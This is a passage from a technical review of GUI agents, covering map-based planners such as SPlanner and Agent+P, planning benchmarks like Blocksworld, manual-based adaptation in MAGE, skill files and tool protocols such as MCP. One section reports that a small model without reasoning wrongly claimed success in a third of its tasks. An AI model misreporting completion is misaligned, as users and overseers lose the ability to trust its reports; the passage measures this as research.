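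Guo and colleagues practise on simulated phones that they can reset, with assigned tasks and a fixed number of attempts. GUI-explorer also restores earlier states, but resetting a phone does not retract anything it has sent to a server. One sample goal in GUI-explorer's prompt is to post "Great content!" as a comment on a video, and the comment would stay online after the reset. A test account would protect the user's data, but not the people who receive the messages.

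Xu and colleagues leave payments and functions that involve several users out of their scoring, because a copy on one machine can't reproduce them. An explorer that avoids such functions for safety will collect the least information about the parts of an app where a wrong step does the most harm. It can still find many of these functions by opening a confirmation window and cancelling. In the notes app, for example, it can discover "Save as PDF" by opening the print window and going back, without changing anything.

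## Planning over a map of the app

GUI-explorer's notes describe what each button does, but the agent still has to work out how to get from one screen to another. Two systems from 2025, SPlanner and Agent+P, use an ordinary search program for this. They store the app as a map, use a language model to choose the destination, and compute the steps to reach it. If the map is right, the route can't include a menu that doesn't exist.

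### A map of five screens

Ma, Xiao and Ye (2025), in *Agent+P*, define a UI transition graph as G = (U, T, ε). U is the set of screens, T is the set of one-way links between them, and ε labels each link with the action that triggers it. A simplified version of the notes app has five screens and eight links:

| Screen | Action | Next screen |
|---|---|---|
| Note list | Tap a note | Open note |
| Note list | Tap the gear | Settings |
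| Settings | Go back | Note list |
| Open note | Go back | Note list |
| Open note | Tap the three dots | Menu |
| Menu | Close it | Open note |
| Menu | Choose Print | Print window |
| Print window | Cancel | Open note |

Breadth-first search finds the shortest route from the note list to the print window. It first checks the screens one action away, which are the open note and Settings, and then the screens one action beyond those. The open note leads to the menu, while Settings leads only back to the list. The menu leads to the print window, which is three actions from the list. Tracing the links backwards gives the plan: tap the note, tap the three dots, choose Print.

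This plan can't include "Open the File menu", because no link has that label. The plan can still be infeasible. If the user has locked the note with a passcode, the graph gives the same three steps, and the third fails.

An extended finite state machine deals with this by adding variables to the map. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Stable Planner*, the paper on SPlanner, write each transition as

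(s, e, a, g(V), u(V), s′)

Here s and s′ are the screens before and after the transition, e is what the user does, a is the function the app performs, if any, and V is the set of variables. The transition can happen only if the guard g(V) holds, and u(V) changes the variables afterwards.

The notes app needs one variable, "locked". The guard on choosing Print is "locked = false". Entering the passcode on the open note is a new transition that sets "locked" to false and stays on the same screen. The search now runs over pairs of a screen and a value of "locked". After two actions, it has reached both the menu with the note still locked, where the guard blocks Print, and the open note with the lock removed. After three, it reaches the menu with the lock removed, and after four, the print window. The plan is to tap the note, enter the passcode, tap the three dots and choose Print.

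Variables make the search larger. With ten yes-or-no settings, five screens give up to 5 × 2¹⁰, or 5,120, combinations. A computer can search those instantly, but somebody has to know which ten settings matter.

### SPlanner's handmade maps

People build SPlanner's map of each app by hand, which takes one to two hours, or longer for complex apps. They list the app's main functions, such as taking a photo, and describe in plain language how to trigger each transition. One description can cover several operations, such as pressing the button at the bottom of the screen to start recording a video and pressing it again after the requested time.

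The language model DeepSeek-V3 picks the apps and functions that a request calls for. Breadth-first search then finds a path through the state machine that performs those functions in order. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the path as a short plan, and a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, carries out the plan on the phone, one screenshot at a time.

On AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks, this agent completed 63.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had scored 35.0% without the planner, and the specialised agent UI-TARS-1.5 had scored 64.2%. The 28.8-point gain over Qwen2.5-VL-72B is large, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the map. The 35.0% is a previously published score, so the two runs may differ in other ways. Mo and colleagues also prompted the executor to reason about each step of the plan, and had a second model interpret the request. Even without a map, plans written by o3 raised a small agent's score on OSWorld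 by six points. The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3 writes the plan without the state machine.

According to Mo and colleagues, SPlanner produced correct plans for the vast majority of tasks, yet the agent failed more than a third of them. Sometimes it skipped steps or added its own. Some tasks required it to read long texts or complex images. In others, the plan was correct but too general. For instance, a plan for deleting duplicate expenses can lead the agent to the right list, but can't specify in advance which entries are duplicates. Most of these failures therefore had causes other than missing information about where to find the app's functions.

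*Agent-SAMA* avoids the manual work by building its state machine while the agent operates the phone. Such a map helps the agent detect an unexpected screen and get back from it, but presumably can't contain a route to a screen the agent has never visited.

### Agent+P and the app's own code

Agent+P builds its first map from the app's code. It decompiles the app, lists the screens, dialogs and panels, and looks for instructions that open one of them. It then traces each instruction back to the button that triggers it. This can find screens that random clicking might miss, but it can also add links to the map that no user can follow.

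The agent corrects the map as it works. If an action leads somewhere unexpected, Agent+P can add the new screen, add a link, or change the action on an existing link. None of these changes deletes a link, so a false link could stay in the map and cause another bad plan.

A language model chooses the target screen from the map and reconsiders the choice each time Agent+P plans. If the model isn't confident, Agent+P picks the screen whose description is closest in meaning to the request. It then writes the map in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and passes it to Fast Downward, an established planning program.

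One of the paper's examples is changing the time zone in Simple Calendar Pro. The map has 12 screens. The opening screen links only to the main calendar, which links to Settings, About, a task editor and an event editor. A model going by convention would probably try Settings, but Settings leads only to event types and widget options. The event editor leads to the time zone screen, so the planner's route is opening screen, main calendar, event editor, time zone.

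Ma and colleagues added Agent+P to four existing agents and tested them on 44 AndroidWorld tasks in five apps where agents often fail, and then on all 116 tasks.

| Agent | 44 tasks, alone | 44 tasks, with Agent+P | All tasks, alone | All tasks, with Agent+P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidRun | 15.9% | 28.4% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| MobileUse | 9.1% | 11.4% | 51.7% | 62.9% |
| T3A | 24.3% | 38.6% | 62.1% | 63.8% |
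| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 58.1% | 62.8% | 80.2% | 82.8% |

The paper's abstract reports T3A's 14.3-point gain on the 44 tasks. On the full benchmark, the map helped DroidRun complete one more task, T3A two more and OpenAI's agent three more. MobileUse completed 13 more, but only about one of these can have come from the supposedly difficult apps.

The two sets of results are also inconsistent. On its own, DroidRun failed about 37 of the 44 tasks but only 26 of all 116, which is impossible if the same agent ran under the same settings. The full benchmark results are safer to rely on, and they suggest a small benefit for most agents.

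The case for maps also depends on large apps being harder for agents. Agents on the public leaderboard scored worse in apps with more screens, but 33 of the 44 test tasks come from two apps whose maps have 14 and 24 screens, no more than the apps that agents handle well.

Maps helped more clearly when the whole task was to reach a screen. When asked to find the privacy policy in each of AndroidWorld's apps, OpenAI's agent succeeded in 60% of cases without Agent+P and 100% with it. DroidRun succeeded in 60% of cases either way, but Agent+P reduced its average number of steps from 6.1 to 3.8.

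Removing or replacing parts of Agent+P shows how much each one helps. With T3A on the 44 tasks, success fell from 38.6% to 34.1% without updates to the map, to 27.3% when only text similarity chose the target, and to 25.0% when breadth-first search replaced the planning program, Fast Downward. Ma and colleagues conclude that simple search visits too many screens, but when every action counts equally, breadth-first search finds a route as short as Fast Downward's. The replacement seems to have given the agent paths in the order the search visited screens. If so, the drop shows that poorly ordered directions are about as useless as none, since T3A alone scored 24.3%.

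The model picked the right destination screen at the first step in 40 of the 44 tasks, and by the fourth step in all 44. T3A still failed more than 60% of the tasks, rarely because of a wrong destination. With Agent+P, as with SPlanner, a good route often doesn't lead to a finished task.

### The case for an outside checker

KnowAgent, which Yuqi Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an earlier and looser version of the same idea for tasks in text. They used "planning hallucination" to mean sequences with unnecessary or conflicting actions, such as looking something up in a page before searching for the page. KnowAgent gives the model a list of actions and rules about which action may follow which, and trains it on its own filtered attempts. Because these rules cover only kinds of action, a model could follow a rule to open a menu before choosing an item from it and still plan to use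 a File menu that the notes app doesn't have. The model also receives the rules as text and can break them, whereas a search program can only follow paths in its graph.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules in the prompt aren't enough. According to the paper, planning requires knowing what each available action needs and changes, and then combining the actions into a sequence in which no step spoils a later one. Language models are a rich but unreliable source of that knowledge. But people who credit them with planning have often seen them supply only this knowledge, for example in a sensible-looking wedding plan that nobody tries to carry out.

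They doubt that a model can assemble a plan, partly because it spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is. It also can't be trusted to check its own work. When GPT-4 had to colour graphs so that no neighbouring points shared a colour, it was as bad at judging solutions as at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings.

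LLM-Modulo is a proposed remedy in which a language model suggests a plan and separate programs check it against a formal model of the task. If a check fails, the software sends the errors back and the language model tries again. With a program called VAL as the checker, the success rate rose to 82% on stacking puzzles within 15 rounds and to 70% on delivery puzzles.

The argument holds even if models can plan. Every plan that leaves the loop has passed the check, so its correctness depends on the checker, not the model. A poor model just fails to produce a plan more often. Even when a model is right 99% of the time, we can't tell from its output which 1% of plans are wrong, and a sound checker catches them before anyone acts.

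SPlanner and Agent+P differ somewhat from the design recommended by Kambhampati and colleagues, who object to using a language model merely as a translator for a planning program, since such programs can handle only problems that fit their formal language. But their design also needs an accurate model of the task, which is missing in an unfamiliar app. They suggest that a language model could draft one for experts to correct, which would again take something like SPlanner's two hours of work per app.

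### Stacking blocks under false names

The main experimental support for this view came from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022). *PlanBench* uses formal puzzles, such as Blocksworld, because on common-sense tasks it's hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving a plan from its training.

The prompt, which *ARBOR* (2026) reproduces, states all the rules in plain English. A hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and can move a block only if no other block is on top of it. Suppose blocks B and C are on the table, block A is on B, and the goal is to put B on C. The solution is to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on C. Picking up B first would break the rules because A is on top of it.

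*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version, keeps the same logic but changes the names. Picking up a block might become "attacking" an object. The four-step solution is still correct once each word is replaced. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names, but a model that relies on remembered stories about stacking blocks can no longer draw on them.

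In 2024, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 ordinary puzzles, GPT-4o solved 35.5%, and GPT-4 solved about 35%. On the disguised version, GPT-4 solved one puzzle and the other two models solved none. The LLM-Modulo loop solved only about 10% of the disguised puzzles, even with VAL checking the model's attempts, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

These results were a serious problem for the common explanation that models plan badly in apps because they lack facts, since the prompt contained every rule. If a model can't use unfamiliar rules in its prompt, describing an unfamiliar app to it shouldn't help much either.

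### Reasoning models on the same kind of puzzle

This has changed for the strongest models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight kinds of puzzle. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's have at most five blocks and solutions of up to 16 steps. For the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planning program, had 30 minutes per task.

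| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 repeats the old pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solves only 14 fewer tasks when they are disguised. Recognising famous puzzles from their structure can't explain this result. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle in four of the eight kinds of task, but it solved seven fewer tasks in those four kinds and seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

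The models use more computation than Scorpion Maidu, which often needs seconds on one processor. Gemini sometimes used all of its 65,536 reasoning tokens, and it needed many more tokens for disguised tasks than for undisguised ones. The ability to write more tokens for a harder problem also weakens the argument from fixed computation per token, because it lets a model do more work on that problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open model, typically reasoned for 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it solved a disguised Blocksworld puzzle.

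Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, also disguised Blocksworld, as an abstract graph with no towers or table. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for ordinary puzzles with over 100 target blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently above 150.

By October 2026, some models made no errors on a fairly demanding test. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models a 4-by-4 sliding puzzle and asked for the complete list of moves in one reply, with no tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each solved all 960 trials, which used puzzles whose shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves. They also solved every trial with a shortest solution of 50 or 60 moves. The smaller Claude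 Haiku 4.5 solved 56.0% of the 960. Most of its failures were sequences of legal moves that never reached the goal.

Despite the perfect scores, only 26.7% of Astra's solutions and 10.1% of Opus 5.5's were as short as possible. The researchers chose boards that can be solved without ever moving a tile away from its destination, which excludes some of the hardest ones.

Weaker models still depend on familiar words. In Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, the share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% when the researchers renamed all the predicates, the terms that describe the state of the blocks. The model still answered every time, but wrote more actions that the rules didn't allow. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that direct planning by a language model solved 0% of two disguised versions, while a hybrid of a search method and the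 open model Qwen3-32B solved 74.0% and 78.7%.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that among open models of up to 27 billion parameters, larger models and those that reasoned at length were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. They were little better at judging which states are reachable. A search over an app's map computes this, so SPlanner's approach may suit small models that run on a phone even if the largest models no longer need it.

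### From puzzles to apps

A model that can plan hundreds of correct moves from unfamiliar rules should be able to find a three-step route through 12 screens of a calendar. If it instead writes a plan around a File menu that doesn't exist, it probably didn't know the rules of the app. Inability to plan, one of the main alternatives to the common explanation, is therefore unlikely to be the cause in the leading models of 2026, but it could still be the cause in small models.

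The inference has a weak point, because Blocksworld puzzles supply complete and true rules. In an app, the agent has to find out the rules, decide when it has explored enough, and notice when an assumption was wrong, and Blocksworld doesn't test whether it can. Nor does it test whether the agent will guess instead of checking, or misread the screen.

A direct test would give one group of agents the map as plain text and another the finished route. If a strong model did equally well with either, it had lacked only facts about the app. Neither SPlanner nor Agent+P made this comparison. The closest is Agent+P's breadth-first variant, in which directions from the map gave T3A almost no benefit. This result hints that the form of the information matters, but the paper describes the variant too briefly to confirm this.

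Software can also use the map to check a model's plan without finding a route. It can look up each step and reject "open the File menu" because no link has that label. This takes little computation and works before the agent touches anything. The app itself also prevents some errors, since an agent can't press a missing button, but the agent can still delete the wrong note. Neither check would stop the agent from exporting all notes as text when the user wanted one PDF, unless the map also records what each function produces.

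### Correct only for the map

Ma and colleagues call Agent+P's routes "provably correct and optimal". The proof is sound, but it applies only to the graph. If the graph is wrong, the routes may not be correct or optimal in the app itself.

*Effectively Modeling UI Transition Graphs for Android Apps via Reinforcement Learning* describes a relatively accurate and complete map of an app as hard to obtain, even after considerable research on code analysis and exploration. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that code analysis may add impossible links and exploration may miss real ones.

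Some of an app's behaviour can't be predicted from its code or from earlier visits. For example, a shop's server controls which products appear today and whether they are in stock. A map can include a screen called "product page", but it can't show whether the page for a particular pair of shoes exists. Pop-ups and slow-loading screens also cause problems, because Fast Downward plans as if the same action always has the same result.

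Logins pose the same problem as the locked note. The code of a banking app contains a transfer screen, and a graph may show it two taps from the start, but a user who has signed out gets a password form. A state machine can represent this if its builder included a variable for being signed in. App updates make maps out of date, as they do MapAgent's page records, and the planner will keep producing the old route with the same proof.

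A link missing from the map causes an error that is harder to notice. When SPlanner finds no path, it reports that no feasible path exists. Agent+P falls back on describing nearby screens, but in its sample prompt the lack of a plan also means that "the target is unreachable from current location". If the map of the notes app omitted the three-dot menu, either system would treat saving a PDF as impossible, although a user could do it in a few taps.

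## Written instructions: manuals, skill files and declared functions

Agent+P takes its map from an app's code, and people draw SPlanner's maps by hand, but many apps already come with a written description of what they can do. A manual usually gives the menu, the command and the order of the clicks, which a model lacks when it invents a File menu. MAGE, the system presented in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), uses manuals both to write plans and to train the agents that follow them.

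### From a manual to a plan

MAGE first splits the manual into sections at its headings. The Help Center for Slack, the workplace chat platform, yields 2,045 sections, and the guide to the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc yields 536. For each task, MAGE picks the five sections closest to it in meaning, using vectors, as MapAgent does.

A planner then receives the five sections, the task and a screenshot of the first screen, and writes a numbered list of steps. The planner is Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. A smaller agent, either UI-TARS-1.5 (7 billion parameters) or EvoCUA (8 billion), carries out the steps. The plan stays fixed throughout.

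### Practice tasks from the same manual

Even a correct manual can differ from what's on the agent's screen, because users change settings and some lack certain permissions. MAGE therefore also trains the agent in the app. GPT-5.4 reads a section of the manual and writes up to two exercises, each with its own steps. Every exercise starts from a blank document, so some need a setup task first. For a section on hiding columns, GPT-5.4 might write a setup task of typing numbers into three columns and a main task of hiding the second one.

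The agent tries each exercise several times with the steps in its input, and GPT-5.4 judges from the last five screenshots whether it succeeded. Success earns 1 point plus up to 0.1 for speed, and failure earns nothing. Like CoAdapt-GUI, MAGE then trains the agent on how each attempt compares with the others at the same exercise, but it also divides by the standard deviation:

A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

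Suppose the agent makes four attempts. One succeeds in 10 steps, another in 30, and two fail at the 50-step limit. The rewards are 1.1, 1.05, 0 and 0, which gives values of about 1.05, 0.95, −1 and −1. MAGE skips any exercise on which every attempt earns the same reward.

The training signal is noisy. Yoon and colleagues inspected 150 of the exercises and found 84% feasible. Most of the others were ambiguous or needed a file that didn't exist. They also found that GPT-5.4's verdicts matched those of OSWorld's own checking programs in 91 of 114 cases.

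### Results on Slack and Calc

Yoon and colleagues chose Slack because several widely used benchmarks for GUI agents leave it out, so the agents had probably been trained on it less. They wrote 30 Slack tasks and ran each agent five times. MAGE raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5 from 26.67% to 49.33% and that of EvoCUA from 32.67% to 51.33%, gains of roughly seven and six tasks. Across five OSWorld apps, the gains were smaller, at 10.5 points for UI-TARS-1.5 and 6.1 for EvoCUA.

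This fits the common explanation, under which written knowledge should help most where training covered least. But plenty has been written about Slack, so the planner may have known it well even if the agents had rarely clicked through it. The two sets of results also come from different graders. OSWorld checks outcomes with programs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the Slack tasks from screenshots.

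For Calc, Yoon and colleagues also tested the plans and the training separately, with UI-TARS-1.5 as the agent.

| What MAGE added | Success on Calc | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.47% | 5 |
| Training only | 14.89% | 1 |
| Manual-based plans only | 25.53% | 1 |
| Plans and training | 34.04% | 5 |

The middle two figures come from single runs on 47 tasks. The untrained agent's score had a standard deviation of 6.45 points from run to run, so either figure could easily be several points off.

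Even so, training alone did almost nothing. If 228 exercises had taught the agent where to find Calc's functions, it should have done better without a plan too. The agent always had a plan in its input during training, so it probably learned to follow plans but not much about Calc.

### Whether the manual or the planner helps

MAGE gives a small agent both a manual and a planner about four times the agent's size. In one Calc task, UI-TARS-1.5 on its own repeated the same three clicks 16 times and failed at the 50-step limit. With MAGE, it followed a plan to press Ctrl+1, which opens the Format Cells window, and finished in five steps. With the planner but no manual, the agent still opened the same window, using the mouse, and finished in seven steps.

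So the planner already had information about Format Cells. This task succeeded only with a plan, and the manual saved two steps.

Yoon and colleagues varied what the planner received, but they didn't run it without a manual on all 47 tasks. All these results use the trained agent, and only the first is an average of several runs.

| What the planner received | Success on Calc |
|---|---|
| The five most relevant sections | 34.04% |
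| Five random sections | 27.66% |
| The sections ranked sixth to tenth | 14.89% |
| The five most relevant sections of a random quarter of the manual | 17.02% |
| No planner and no manual | 14.89% |

Five random sections out of 536 will seldom be relevant to the task, so the second row approximates a planner that relies on its own knowledge. That planner provides about 13 of the 19 points gained between no plan and the full system. This suggests that about two thirds of the benefit of planning comes from the larger model and one third from the manual.

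The third row makes that split doubtful. With sections ranked sixth to tenth, the agent did no better than with no plan. Chance may explain some of this, as the difference from random sections is only six tasks. But closely related sections may also do harm that random ones don't. A planner can ignore a page about printing when the task is about dates, whereas instructions for a neighbouring function seem to apply. *DeltaReplay*'s phone agent had a similar problem with records of other tasks in the same app.

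Yoon and colleagues judged only 33 of the 47 Calc plans helpful and 34 procedurally correct. The agent completed 16 tasks on average, so it failed at least 17 tasks despite having a helpful plan. An agent of this size therefore has at least as much trouble carrying out a good plan as getting one.

The published results include no such breakdown for Slack, so they can't show whether the manual matters more there. It could, if the planner knew less about Slack than about spreadsheets.

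### Cost and outdated manuals

Adapting UI-TARS-1.5 to an app took an average of 46.6 hours on three high-end graphics processors, plus $37.83 in fees for outside models. Slack took 37 hours and Calc took 95. Nearly all of this went to training. Looking up a manual section and writing a plan requires no training, and this alone produced more than half of the gain on Calc.

Manuals go out of date, just as MapAgent's page records do. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the 2021 Calc manual with one from 2010, success fell from 34.04% to 25.53%. This was still well above the 14.89% without plans, and they conclude that MAGE gets useful guidance even from poor manuals.

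That comparison overstates the value of the 2010 manual, because the planner also draws on its own knowledge. It reached 27.66% with random sections of the 2021 manual, slightly more than with the relevant sections of the 2010 one, so the older manual may have added nothing.

It didn't do much visible harm either, but spreadsheet software changes slowly. If an app had moved its functions, the planner could write a hallucinated step that matched the manual, and MAGE never checks the manual's version against the app's.

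### Plans for iPhone settings

In *PGGA*, Hsiung, Chen and colleagues tested written plans with their Plan-Grounded GUI Agent, which was built at Amazon for device support. The test has 57 tasks in an iPhone's settings, such as changing the language. These tasks depend almost entirely on knowing where things are, and the right switch is three to five menus deep.

Each model worked under three conditions: with only the task, with a plan that GPT-5.4 wrote after searching the web, and with an "expert" plan. A small model produced the expert plans by rewriting the correct sequence of taps as numbered instructions, so results with them show how well an agent can follow a perfect plan, not what any planner could supply.

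| Model | Task only | Plan from a web search | Plan from the correct taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 1.75% | 3.51% | 3.51% |
| PGGA-2B | 7.02% | 19.30% | 54.39% |
| GTA1-7B | 0% | 29.82% | 45.61% |

PGGA-2B is ShowUI-2B trained further on web tasks with a plan in the input. Given the correct steps, the original model completed 2 of 57 tasks and the trained one completed 31. This very small model evidently had to learn to use plans before they helped it much, whereas UI-TARS-1.5 gained 11 points on Calc from MAGE's plans without extra training.

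GTA1-7B, which had no such training, gives the clearest evidence about the role of knowledge. Given only the task, it chose the right type of action, such as a tap, 98.76% of the time, but the right control only 40.66% of the time. With the expert plan, it chose the right control 82.99% of the time. Its ability to locate controls was the same in both cases, so about 70% of its misses came from missing knowledge of which control to use. In the remaining 17% of steps, it mostly failed to locate the right control. These errors are enough to make more than half the tasks fail, since four steps in a row at 83% succeed only about 47% of the time.

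This supports the common explanation better than the plans for OSWorld do. In a settings menu, the order of the steps follows from how the menus are nested, so the agent has little left to work out once it knows where the setting is. The result is weaker because Hsiung and colleagues describe the expert plan inconsistently. In one place they say they built it from the previous steps and the current one, and in another from all the steps. If the plan stopped at the current step, its last line would have told the agent exactly what to do next.

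The models did worse with real instructions, taken from web search, than with correct ones. PGGA-2B lost 35 points and GTA1-7B lost 16. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that PGGA-2B, which they trained to follow plans, also follows bad ones and goes wrong when a step is missing or misplaced, whereas GTA1-7B more often ignores or repairs the mistake. These models are very small by 2026 standards, and a leading model has probably already learned most of an iPhone's settings.

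### Skill files

Unlike manuals, which are written for people, a skill file gives instructions to an agent. It is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, that explains how to do a certain kind of task. The folder sometimes also includes scripts, templates or examples. The agent finds the skills that seem relevant and loads their contents when it needs them. A typical SKILL.md is short, around 1,200 tokens.

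Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million public skills and tested whether such files help. They ran 18 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 87 tasks, with and without expert-written skills. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, so skills help strong models too.

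Skills probably help less on an ordinary task than the average gain suggests. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which excluded many cases where a skill is useless. They also chose the right skills for each task in advance. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that a deployed agent has to choose from whatever is installed, and proposes a benchmark that compares the two situations.

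The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Models are trained heavily on code and mathematics, so this again fits the idea that written knowledge fills gaps in training. But each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, and the quality of the skills may vary between fields.

Tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points and those with medium-length skills gained 21.5, while those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. These are different tasks, so the longest documents may have gone with the hardest problems. But the small gain from comprehensive documentation is consistent with the Calc results, where ten manual sections worked worse than five.

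Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills before starting. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. This is partly because a model gains no new facts by writing down what it already believes, and some of the files confidently stated things that were wrong. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent never found the file it had written.

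All of this took place in a command-line terminal, without menus or buttons. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports a test on phones. Gemini 3.5 Flash explored Android apps, wrote skill files about them, and then attempted 335 tasks. It completed 71.4% with the files and 74.7% without them. The difference is within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that the files helped.

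GUI-explorer's notes, which also came from exploration, did help GPT-4o. A newer model may already know most of what it would write down about common phone apps. None of these studies tested a phone agent with skill files written by the app's own developers, which would be the most likely to contain something new to the model.

### Tools in place of clicks

A developer can also let the agent skip the menus. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, a program offers an agent a list of tools. *MCPWorld* (2025) explains that the agent receives each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code would take an agent at least four actions on the screen, but only one tool call.

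The list of declared functions shows the model which actions are available. It leaves out where each function is on the screen because the agent no longer needs to know. It resembles SayCan's fixed list of skills. The model can still name a tool that isn't on the list, but software can reject the call before it runs.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 158 tools for seven of OSWorld's applications. At each step the agent could call a tool or use the screen. The table shows success rates with a limit of 50 steps.

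| Agent | Screen only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Agent-S2.5 (o3 with UI-TARS) | 47.1% | 49.5% |

The conference version of *OSWorld-MCP* revises Claude's gain up to 6.1 points and o3's gain with a limit of 15 steps down from 12.1 points to 9.3.

The tools probably helped o3 mainly by letting it avoid clicking, which it did badly, rather than by making up for a lack of knowledge about the apps. Agent-S2.5, in the last row, also uses o3 but leaves element location to a version of UI-TARS. It scored 47.1% without any tools, and adding them raised its score by only 2.4 points.

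The tools also fit the benchmark's tasks more closely than a developer's general-purpose tools would, even after reviewers removed those that fitted only a single task. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve OSWorld's own tasks and turned 72 of the working solutions into candidate tools, alongside 192 from existing sources.

A long list of tools can also lower an agent's success rate. By default, the agent receives only the tools for the app it is using. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 158 at once, its success rate with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three systems that give web agents tools and found that the tools generally increased token use and that only one system needed fewer steps.

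### Why agents leave tools unused

Jia and colleagues report that even Claude 4 Sonnet had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3%. The name is misleading, because the measure counts only tasks where the agent both made the choice about tools that reviewers expected and succeeded. The rate therefore can't exceed the success rate, which was 43.3%. Claude made the expected choice in more than four fifths of the tasks it completed successfully.

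In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 of these tasks. The version that reasons before acting called a tool in 23.9% of the tasks where one applied, compared with 13.9% for the version that doesn't reason. With tools available, the reasoning version's score rose from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the other version's fell from 25.4% to 19.5%.

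The version without reasoning invented tool names 97 times, all in two tasks. These are clear hallucinations, since the input listed the tools the model could call at that point. But they affected too few tasks to explain the drop. Without reasoning, the model wrongly reported success in 33.0% of tasks, compared with 21.7% with reasoning.

Some of the reasoning version's gain can't come from tools either. In the media player VLC, its success rate rose from 24.7% to 40.0% even though it never called a tool. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance.

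They then trained the reasoning version with a reward for using tools. Its use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33%, but it did not complete more tasks. They conclude that the hard part is calling the tools correctly. An agent can know that a function exists and what inputs it takes but still fill in the wrong values.

### Functions that apps and websites declare

For most of the tools in OSWorld-MCP, someone other than the app's developer decided what the agent could do. In two recent schemes, the developer decides. One is AppFunctions for Android, which Google (2026) announced in February as an early beta. A developer marks functions in the app's code and describes them in comments. When the developer builds the app, a library turns these into a file that Android indexes, and an agent with permission can search the index and call the functions.

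Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a task app that declares `createTask`, with a title and an optional time and place. If the agent leaves out something essential, the function can return an error with the reason it failed. In the notes app, a developer could declare a function that exports a note as a PDF. The agent would not need to find the Print window, and if the user had locked the note, the function could report that in an error.

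The declaration is part of the app, so the same update can change the app's functions and their description. If the developer keeps the description accurate, this avoids the main weakness of manuals and stored maps, which is that they go out of date when the app changes.

WebMCP does much the same for websites. In Google's *WebMCP and AI agents*, a site registers a tool called `bookSlot` and declares that it requires a date, time, name and email address. Google (2026) says such explicit definitions are there "to reduce hallucination or misunderstanding" and that WebMCP makes agents more accurate, but gives no figures.

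Neither scheme is widely usable yet. Android lets only authorised system assistants call other apps' functions, and developers who want Gemini to use theirs have to join a preview. Chrome is trialling WebMCP, and the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group describes WebMCP's specification as a draft. An agent also has to visit a site to find out whether it offers any tools.

The closest controlled test is the other half of the phone experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a model wrote functions that read or change an app's stored data directly, such as one that adds a calendar event. Programs then tested related functions in sequence, such as creating, reading and deleting an entry, and 113 of the 121 proposed functions passed. With these functions, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 79.2% of tasks in an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 74.7% in 8.1 steps using only the screen. It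 completed 77.0% when it could type commands to the phone but had no ready-made functions.

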